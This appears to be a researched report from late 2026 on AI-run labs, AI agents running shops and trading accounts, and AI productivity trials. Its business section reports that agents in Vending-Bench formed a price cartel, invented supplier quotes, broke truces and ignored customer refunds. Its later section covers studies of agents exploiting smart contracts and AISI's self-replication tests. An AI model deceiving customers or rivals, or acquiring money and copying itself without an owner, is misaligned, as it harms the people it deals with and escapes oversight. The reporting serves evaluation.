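OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked it to reduce the cost of making proteins without living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next ones. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, about 200 a day, with minimal human intervention.

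The cost of a gram of protein fell from the previous record of $698 to $422, according to SynBioBeta, a reduction of 40%. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the yield also rose by 27%. The two figures are related:

cost per gram = cost of the mixture per litre / grams of protein per litre

If the yield and cost figures have the same baseline, the 27% higher yield alone would have reduced the cost from $698 to about $550. Reaching $422 also required a mixture about 23% cheaper per litre. GPT-5 therefore raised the yield while lowering the cost of the ingredients, although cheaper ingredients could easily have reduced the yield.

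The result is less informative about how well GPT-5 chooses experiments. The 40% is measured against an earlier record, not against what human scientists or ordinary optimisation software would have achieved with the same robots. The cost figures are for one protein that laboratories use as a standard, and other proteins may behave differently. The goal was also a number that could be measured automatically, as in the kernel contests where agents do best.

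The preprint had not passed peer review when the companies released it in February 2026. But Ginkgo sells the improved mixture, according to a press release on ManufacturingTomorrow, so other laboratories can buy it and measure the yield, which is easier than repeating 36,000 experiments.

Better designs can also reduce the number of experiments. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Designing them is an early step in making some drugs. Claude succeeded with 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, depending on the set-up, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that two outside companies helped test the designs in the laboratory, and gives a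 success rate of 26.7% for Claude Mythos Preview when it worked on all the targets together.

At a success rate of 12.5%, a team would have to test 23 independent designs for a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked, compared with ten at 26.7%. In practice, successes cluster on the easier targets, so the reduction would be smaller for difficult ones. On one target, Claude's best design bound about 11 times as tightly as the winner of an earlier open competition, according to SelectScience's *Carterra enables Anthropic's autonomous AI Protein Design Study*. The investigators tested both proteins side by side on the same equipment.

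### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) claims that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days, a biologist in Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same system for four years and had told Claude about it.

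Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They gave it five examples and a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents running Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input. The agents opened new tasks, reviewed each other's work and wrote 19 reports for the scientists.

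One agent, looking at raw DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye" beside an unusual enzyme. Before reporting the pattern, it counted the repeats and checked whether known systems had similar ones and whether anyone had published on them. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART. Its researchers did all the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They confirmed that the repeats produce a set of short RNA molecules, but had not shown that the enzyme is active.

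Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*, Anthropic claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and a partner protein. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputes this. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. He says his group recognised the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had used Claude for years to write code and edit drafts, and had given it his dissertation and an unpublished manuscript about the enzyme system.

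The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) carries an investigation by The New York Times, which reviewed messages, figures and other records of Mestre's work that appear to show Claude was extensively involved in it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he had talked with Mestre about the system for years and that many in the field knew of it. Mestre's group therefore has a good case for having found it first. But the group had published nothing on the repeats, so Claude's literature search could easily have missed them.

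Whether Claude found the system independently is harder to settle. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists cannot see them. Mestre doubts that agents could have found something so rare so quickly, because the repeats are hard to distinguish from random sequences. He also noticed that Claude had used public data from a 2022 experiment that his group had analysed too. Both points are reasons for suspicion, but anyone could have used the data, and Mestre concedes that "coincidences happen". Outsiders would need the exact prompts and the agents' full logs to look for signs of his work, and Anthropic did not publish the prompts.

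If Anthropic is right, the dispute over priority barely weakens its claim about Claude's abilities. Agents would have spotted in a day a pattern that specialists considered worth years of study, and Mestre's earlier work would independently confirm that the pattern is real. Comparing 21.5 hours with four years would still be misleading, because Mestre's group was also trying to understand the system. If Claude had learned about the repeats from his drafts, both the evidence of its ability and the confirmation of the pattern would be much weaker. Buckmaster's complaint about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof raised the same problem, which will probably recur as more scientists show unpublished work to the models.

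Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and working out what it does is the real discovery, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding preliminary but suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota found the results interesting but said that they didn't demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

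Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family and tested the result. According to the company, Claude chose which leads to follow and noticed an unexpected pattern. That goes beyond following instructions but falls well short of explaining how a new biological system works.

### Novices with a chatbot

In these projects, experts chose the tasks and judged the results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could help people with little laboratory experience. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks of work in the summer of 2025. All could use ordinary internet sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use frontier models without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The five tasks represented skills that could be misused, and the participants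 received no instructions on how to do them.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. But so few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The true success rate with models could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate.

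The researchers then combined data from all five tasks and estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Of the 22 intermediate steps, 21 were also reached by more people in the group with models than in the other group. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none. A trial would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase from 6.6%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

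Participants with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, so the weak result wasn't due to lack of use. On one task that needed detailed analysis, the models often gave wrong answers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. By the end, participants with models thought less of the models' help, while those without had become more convinced that models would have helped.

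Hong and colleagues describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind, but its models were more than a year old by late 2026. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in analysis, but they may not improve a novice's manual skill as much. An automated laboratory could remove the need for much of that skill, so its operators would have to check what their customers order.

### What limits the pace

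The main systems automated different parts of a project:

| System | Question | Hypotheses or designs | Bench work | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | People | AI | People | People |
| Robin | People | AI | People | AI |
| Kosmos | People | AI | None; existing data | AI |
| AI Scientist | AI, within a template | AI | None; code only | AI |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo | People | AI | Robots | AI |
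| Claude's enzyme search | People | AI | People | AI for the database search |

By late 2026, an agent could work toward a given goal for hours in a database, or for months in a laboratory built for it. In all the cases with physical experiments, people chose the goal, and in most, people were also needed at the bench. Amodei did not rule out letting Claude operate the equipment at Anthropic's laboratory later.

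Companies agree more about what the bottleneck is than about how soon it will disappear. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that much of life science is limited by how quickly scientists can run, revise and repeat experiments, and that autonomous laboratories are built to remove this limit. Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested Claude's binders, expects AI to send thousands of designs to automated laboratories and learn from the results. Both companies have a commercial interest in this future, but the Ginkgo project shows that it is possible for at least some experiments.

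How much faster research would get depends on how much of the bench work robots can speed up. Suppose a project takes a year, with eight months spent at the bench. If AI eliminated the other four months of work, the project would go only 1.5 times as fast. If robots also cut the bench work to two months, it would go six times as fast.

Robots do best with short, standardised experiments that they can run in parallel. They cannot speed up studies that have to wait for a patient's disease to progress, and a new kind of experiment may need equipment that nobody has automated. Replication also takes time at another laboratory, whose staff must think the claim is worth checking. Generating hypotheses quickly adds to these delays, because a system that proposes drugs for ten diseases in ten weeks creates years of work for the people who run clinical trials.

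Automated laboratories are therefore likely to remove the limit first in fields such as protein production and chemical screening, where a machine can measure success within hours or days. In most of medicine, experiments will probably limit progress for much longer, though better designs should reduce the number that fail. Even in basic biology, the work that follows a fast search can be slow. Claude found ART in less than a day, but in October Anthropic's scientists still didn't know what it does.

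## Agents trading and running businesses

Profit is a simple measure of success for a shop or a trading account, and most research has no equivalent. By late 2026, the best agents reliably made a profit in a simulated vending business. With real money, they often lost some of it, and the most successful shop depended on people to stock the shelves, approve purchases and get the agent out of bad deals.

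### A simulated vending machine

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents. They designed *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether an agent can run a simple business for a long time. The agent finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices and keeps a simulated vending machine stocked. None of these tasks is difficult, but one misunderstanding can ruin the rest of the run.

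One run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted only about 18 simulated days. The model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to restock the vending machine failed. Instead of waiting, it looked for a support team that didn't exist, sent urgent emails about a "critical business failure" and declared the business closed. It then sent another emergency email complaining about fees charged after the closure. The same model managed the machine well in its best run, so it had the necessary skills but did not reliably recover from small errors.

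Andon Labs' harder *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Gemini 3 Pro scored just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6 just over $8,000. By late September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515. Long spirals like Sonnet's are no longer the main problem for the best models, which now use their tools at a steady rate all year with no sign of deteriorating.

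Vending-Bench 2 has no measured human baseline. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times Astra's balance. The estimate multiplies an expected $206 a day by 302 days. An ordinary person new to the simulation might do much worse.

How soon models might reach $63,000 depends on how one extends the trend. The straight line Andon Labs fits to the best scores rises by $822 a month, and at that rate models would take almost five years to get there. But the best score nearly tripled in the roughly ten months between Gemini 3 Pro and Astra, and if it kept multiplying at that pace, it would reach $63,000 in just over a year.

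The score also leaves out the cost of the model, which writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a run. At $10 per million tokens, for example, this output would cost $600 to $1,000, a small part of Astra's profit but more than its starting capital.

### How the agents make their profits

Earlier models lost money partly because they trusted people too much. GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that had gone out of business, and bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. Newer models bargain much harder, sometimes dishonestly. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run vending machines at the same location, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers.

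Opus 5 invented quotes from competing suppliers and broke 11 price truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It paid only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. Real customers could dispute the charge or stop buying, so the same conduct would probably earn less in a real business than in the simulation. Dishonesty wasn't necessary to win, since GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still came first.

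Agents do worse when the business is more spread out. *AutoVend* (2026) gives them a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a rule-based stock-control program. Vending companies could use such a program without paying for a language model, so beating it is a sensible minimum standard for an agent.

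### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same kind of business with real goods in 2025. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the products, set prices and talked with customers through the company's chat system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

According to Anthropic, Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products but bad at making money from them. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced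 an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 in about a month, according to *AI Runs the Store*.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the shop expanded to New York and London. Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, research prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making it follow a procedure of checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Because these changes overlapped, it's unclear from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the better models.

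Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model, so the chief executive tended to miss the same things as the shopkeeper.

People still delivered the goods, filled the shelves and approved every purchase. They also stopped the agents from signing a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. Most customers were Anthropic employees, some of whom had tired of tricking Claudius by then. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters became the customers, they talked the agent into giving away its stock. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

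Even without such tricks, the sums were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of just over $14,000 from seven real machines, before costs.

### A shop with employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent built on Claude models. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna chose the goods, interviewed applicants and hired staff.

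After five months, just over $60,000 remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about the same. The balance had fallen by about $40,000, but the true loss was probably larger, because Andon Labs presumably paid some of the bills separately. The shop itself can have spent at most about $60,000, and five months' rent and the AI would have used up $57,500 of that, leaving $2,500 for all the stock and wages.

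Some of Luna's decisions were bad, such as charging $48 for a book with a list price of $25. It also lost track of its attendance policy. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recommended dismissal only after the lab prompted it to look up its policies, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The lab's staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. A clerk quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) said it was almost like running the shop alongside "an AI that has a checklist".

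A new shop can easily lose money in its first five months under a human manager too, and nobody ran a second shop for comparison. The cost of the AI is more informative than the loss, because a shop that spends as much on AI as it takes in can't make a profit however well it is managed. It would need much higher sales or a cheaper model.

### Trading contests

A trading agent doesn't have to manage a shop or staff, so it avoids many of these problems. In Alpha Arena, which the research firm Nof1 launched on 18 October 2025, six models traded cryptocurrency for 17 days with $10,000 each. They received market data but no news. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* presents the live market as a test that models can't memorise.

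In a trading tournament between six AI models, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other four models lost between 42% and 59%, and the combined value of the six accounts fell from $60,000 to about $42,000. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports a slightly higher loss for GPT-5, at over 62%.

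HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports a six-week live contest in 2026. Four model families appear in both sets of results, though probably in different versions:

| Family | Alpha Arena, 17 days | HKU, six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +22% | nearly +10% |
| DeepSeek | +5% | −15% |
| Claude | −42% | substantial loss |
| GPT | −59% or −63% | near break-even |

Qwen won both times, while DeepSeek went from second place to last. Nof1 itself warned that the first results "may be the result of luck", according to Asianet Newsable. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that six traders have no skill at all, and that each account typically moves up or down by 4% a day. Random movements grow with the square root of time, so the standard deviation after 17 days is:

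4% × √17 ≈ 16.5%

The best of six independent results from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. The luckiest of the six traders would therefore gain about 21% on average (1.27 × 16.5%), almost exactly what Qwen made.

Now suppose that a trader really is skilled and gains an average of 0.1% a day, which would be an excellent return. For the average gain to reach twice its standard error, the contest would have to last:

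(2 × 4% / 0.1%)² = 6,400 days

That is over 17 years. An account that moved by only 1% a day would still need 400 days. Qwen's two wins are better evidence than one would be, but two short contests are far from enough.

Luck is a less convincing explanation for the large losses. On the same assumptions, a 42% loss is about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, and four of the six models lost at least that much. This suggests that the models traded badly, unless the accounts were much more volatile than 4% a day or the models held similar positions and fell together. Higher volatility would also make Qwen's gain even weaker evidence of skill.

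### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is a fairer test of judgement than a few weeks of trading, because one tournament can include hundreds of separate questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs seasonal cups in which people and AI systems predict events such as elections. The best AI system came 25th in one cup in 2025 and eighth of 549 in the next. In the cup that ended in January 2026, a system called Mantic came fourth, ahead of 99% of the human entrants. The cups reward entrants who answer every question and keep their forecasts up to date, which is easier for a program than for a person with limited time.

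Professional forecasters are harder to beat, and were still ahead of AI systems in spring 2026 when Metaculus compared them on the same sets of questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that the best systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale by July, compared with 36 for top professionals, and would draw level about six months later. The estimate assumes that systems with specialised software are nine months ahead of plain models. That assumption was about nine months old, and several people in the field thought it too cautious.

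Good forecasts don't automatically make money. In a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price reflects what other traders expect. If a contract costs 60 cents and the true probability is 65%, a buyer makes 5 cents on average. A forecaster who beats most entrants in a tournament still has no advantage if the market price is just as accurate. Even with a 5-cent advantage, a trader would need about 360 independent bets before the average profit was twice its standard error. A program can follow that many questions more easily than a person, but each market must also have enough money in it to be worth the effort.

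### Unlawful and unsupervised acquisition

Researchers have also tested whether agents could steal money. In a study that Anthropic published in late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had agents carry out simulated attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Three models could together have taken up to $4.6 million from contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. Two contracts accounted for 92% of this, and the researchers already knew that every contract in the set was vulnerable.

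Searching for new flaws was much less profitable. Two models each examined 2,849 recent contracts and each found two unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, which left a profit of about $109 per flaw before paying any staff. Newer models would probably find more flaws at a lower cost per success, so this small margin is not an upper limit. However, a real attacker independently used one of the flaws four days later, so anyone searching for such flaws has competition.

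AISI has tested some of the abilities an agent would need to survive without an owner. *RepliBench* divides self-replication into obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), running the copy on new machines and keeping it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 tests, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. Those two did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, and worst at getting established on new machines and staying there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. They are now more than a year old, so their results are weak evidence about whether Astra could replicate itself in real conditions.

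### Why none of them got rich

Identity checks are a much bigger obstacle to an agent acting without an owner than to a person who wants an agent to make money. Banks and cloud companies check who their customers are, and AISI considers passing such checks crucial for an agent to use ordinary finance. An agent with a willing owner can use the owner's legal identity. Luna did not have to pass such checks, because Andon Labs signed the lease, provided the card and formally employed the staff. In September 2026, Andon Labs began offering a platform called Pion, which lets people hand a business to agents with access to email, telephones and banking.

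Trading takes a lot of capital to earn much. A 10% gain on a $10,000 account is only $1,000, and a trader who makes 20% a year needs $5 million to earn $1 million. A vending machine needs little capital, but spending more on it doesn't bring more people past it. An agent could add more machines, but each would need a site and somebody to fill it.

Competition limits how much a business can gain from a better model, since rivals can rent the same one. In Vending-Bench Arena, competition led to price wars. A lasting advantage would have to come from something rivals couldn't get, such as a better location, private data or a model that its developer did not release.

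## Productivity trials and data from firms

Most companies that buy AI want it to help their existing employees, whereas Andon Labs' agents ran shops more or less alone. By late 2026, there was good evidence that AI tools made programmers write much more code, weaker evidence that programmers finished much more software, and no sign that people were using more software. Most of the evidence comes from software because programmers took up AI early and their tools record what they produce.

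### The slowdown of 2025

Early trials tested code completion, in which a model suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a code completion tool to a random subset of their developers. Among the 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. But the number of completed tasks can rise without any extra work, for example if developers split one task into two.

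*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

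The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that it would cut the time by nearly 40%.

Screen recordings show that the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best, where the model had the least to add. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up work on a new project or on unfamiliar code.

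Those models are long out of date, so the 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant because many later claims about productivity are based on people's own estimates of how much time they save.

### Why the follow-up was hard to trust

METR, where Becker and colleagues work, began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Chance could explain either result, since the plausible ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

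METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the people and jobs that benefited most from AI were missing from the data. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

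Suppose a developer has 100 jobs of equal length, and AI halves the time for 30 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true time saving is 15%. If the developer enters all 70 of the other jobs in a trial but only ten of those 30, the measured saving will be about 6%.

Timing the work had also become harder because some developers ran an agent on one job while they worked on another, so they couldn't say how long either had taken. One developer finished none of the jobs assigned to be done without AI.

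METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless says that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from more recent models. That may well be true, but METR's case depends heavily on what developers said in interviews and surveys. The refusals show that developers valued the tools, but not necessarily that the tools made them faster. Some developers in the first trial said AI made the work take less effort, which could be worth having even if it saved no time.

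### Trials from 2026

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial outside programming, with 50 product designers and 50 product managers. Participants had to make three changes to a social media app, such as producing a dark version of a screen. Half of them, chosen at random, could use Figma Make, which creates designs from written requests. Among people who finished, those with the tool took about 20% less time.

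The product managers gained most, mainly on the simpler tasks. The designers on their own showed no statistically significant saving overall and saved time only on the most complex task. AI may therefore have helped people more with work outside their speciality than with work they already did well.

The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool, though an outside firm recruited the participants and supervised the sessions. The tasks left out much of what designers do, because participants copied a finished picture and didn't have to decide what the app should look like. The 20% figure covers only people who finished, so it could be misleading if the tool changed who gave up.

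A much larger trial took place in August 2026 at an Indian IT services firm. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a plan to randomly assign 6,806 employees to work with no AI, a small Claude model, or a choice of models that included larger Claude models. They expected about 5,000 to attend. Participants would spend seven hours on programming tasks that hidden tests would mark automatically. In half of the tasks, the instructions would be a transcript of a conversation with a non-technical colleague, so participants would have to work out the requirements themselves.

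The registration contains no results, but two design choices could skew the eventual results in opposite directions. The researchers removed every task that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt, which will probably make AI look less useful than it is in ordinary work. The firm also took away employees' usual AI tools without warning. Employees who had come to rely on those tools might do worse without them than if they had never had them, which would make AI look more useful.

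### One company's plan to double output

When developers won't give up AI for an experiment, researchers can observe them at work instead. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. The measure of output was pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

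The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues measured how much each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, relative to the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. For example, if one developer's output rose by 50% while comparable coworkers' rose by 20%, the estimated effect would be a gain of 25% (1.5/1.2 = 1.25).

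Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the April 2026 level of use. Only about 12% came as soon as a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up with use. The size of the gain is uncertain, partly because productive developers may use AI more. Two stricter methods put the average gain since adoption at 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows over time.

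There is little sign that developers found ways to meet the company's target without doing more work. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so they were not splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. However, bug fixes rose faster than other changes, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

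AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects the estimated gain was 12%, which could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in large, mature projects, though the newer projects also used more modern technology. Among managers, many of whom had written little code before, output rose by 86%. Similarly, product managers gained more than designers in Figma's trial.

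The company struggled to check all this code. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% of changes by the end, up from about 19%.

The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes, which suggests that quality did not fall sharply. Reversals are a crude measure, though, because a flaw may go unnoticed for months. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites less reassuring data from Faros, which sells tools for measuring engineering work. Among 22,000 developers, time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than productivity.

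Human review has also declined in some open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappears when every contributor is weighted equally, so it probably comes from a few very prolific people rather than a general habit of merging AI code without human review.

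### How a large gain shrinks

The company's records stop at accepted code, but Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers through to the software they released. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Matching on activity matters because people may adopt a tool just as they start a big project, when their output would have risen anyway. As a further check, they applied the same method to coding tools that don't use AI.

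The table shows the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task on their own.

| What they counted | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Some of the shrinkage is just a change of units. AI can write long-winded code, and six times as many lines per commit doesn't mean six times as much progress. But software also has to pass through several stages, and people do part of the work at each. Demirer and colleagues model a stage roughly like this:

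Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the stage's output, X is the input from the previous stage, and H is the human effort at this stage. This report uses equal weights to keep the arithmetic simple. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra X can make up for a shortage of H. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3.

Suppose that X, H and Y all start at 1, and AI then produces ten times as much code while human effort stays the same:

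first stage: (½ · 10⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

second stage: (½ · 1.26⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.10

third stage: (½ · 1.10⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.05

In this example, ten times as much code leads to only 5% more finished software. Even unlimited code would raise the first stage's output by no more than 26%, because reviewers could not keep up. If AI also doubled each reviewer's capacity, that stage would produce 2.5 times as much as before. The measured increase in releases is larger, partly because agents also help with some later stages.

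Counting releases could understate progress. Developers made about 1.9 times as many pull requests per release as before, so each release may have contained more improvements. For example, a team that releases monthly might put twice as much into each version without changing its release count.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, though it barely changed in one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of the four marketplaces. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. Demirer and colleagues cite a similar pattern in books, where Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI tripled the number of new releases on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality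 fell.

Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found the good ones yet. People also have limited time for apps, so a better app may take users from an older one without raising total use. The marketplaces leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could save money without anyone downloading it.

### What usage and revenue show

Adoption surveys are weak evidence of how much companies gain from generative AI. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 79% of organisations had adopted it "to some degree", which could include both a company where one team uses a chatbot and a company where agents write most of the code.

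OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, reports that the average active business user sent 3.5 times as many weekly requests to its frontier models in late November as in late April. Total requests per user rose only 40%, so the frontier models' share of requests rose to about 2.5 times its April level. Much of the growth in frontier use therefore came from people switching to more capable models.

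OpenAI also checked whether usage grew most where the models had improved most. It grouped the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, into 19 departments such as engineering and marketing. Departments where the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 was larger tended to increase their share of frontier requests faster, with a correlation of 0.34.

A correlation of 0.34 means that benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth (0.34²). With only 19 departments, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.1 and 0.7, so there may be no relationship. Even a strong correlation would show only that people try better models on more of their work, because OpenAI did not measure the value of that work.

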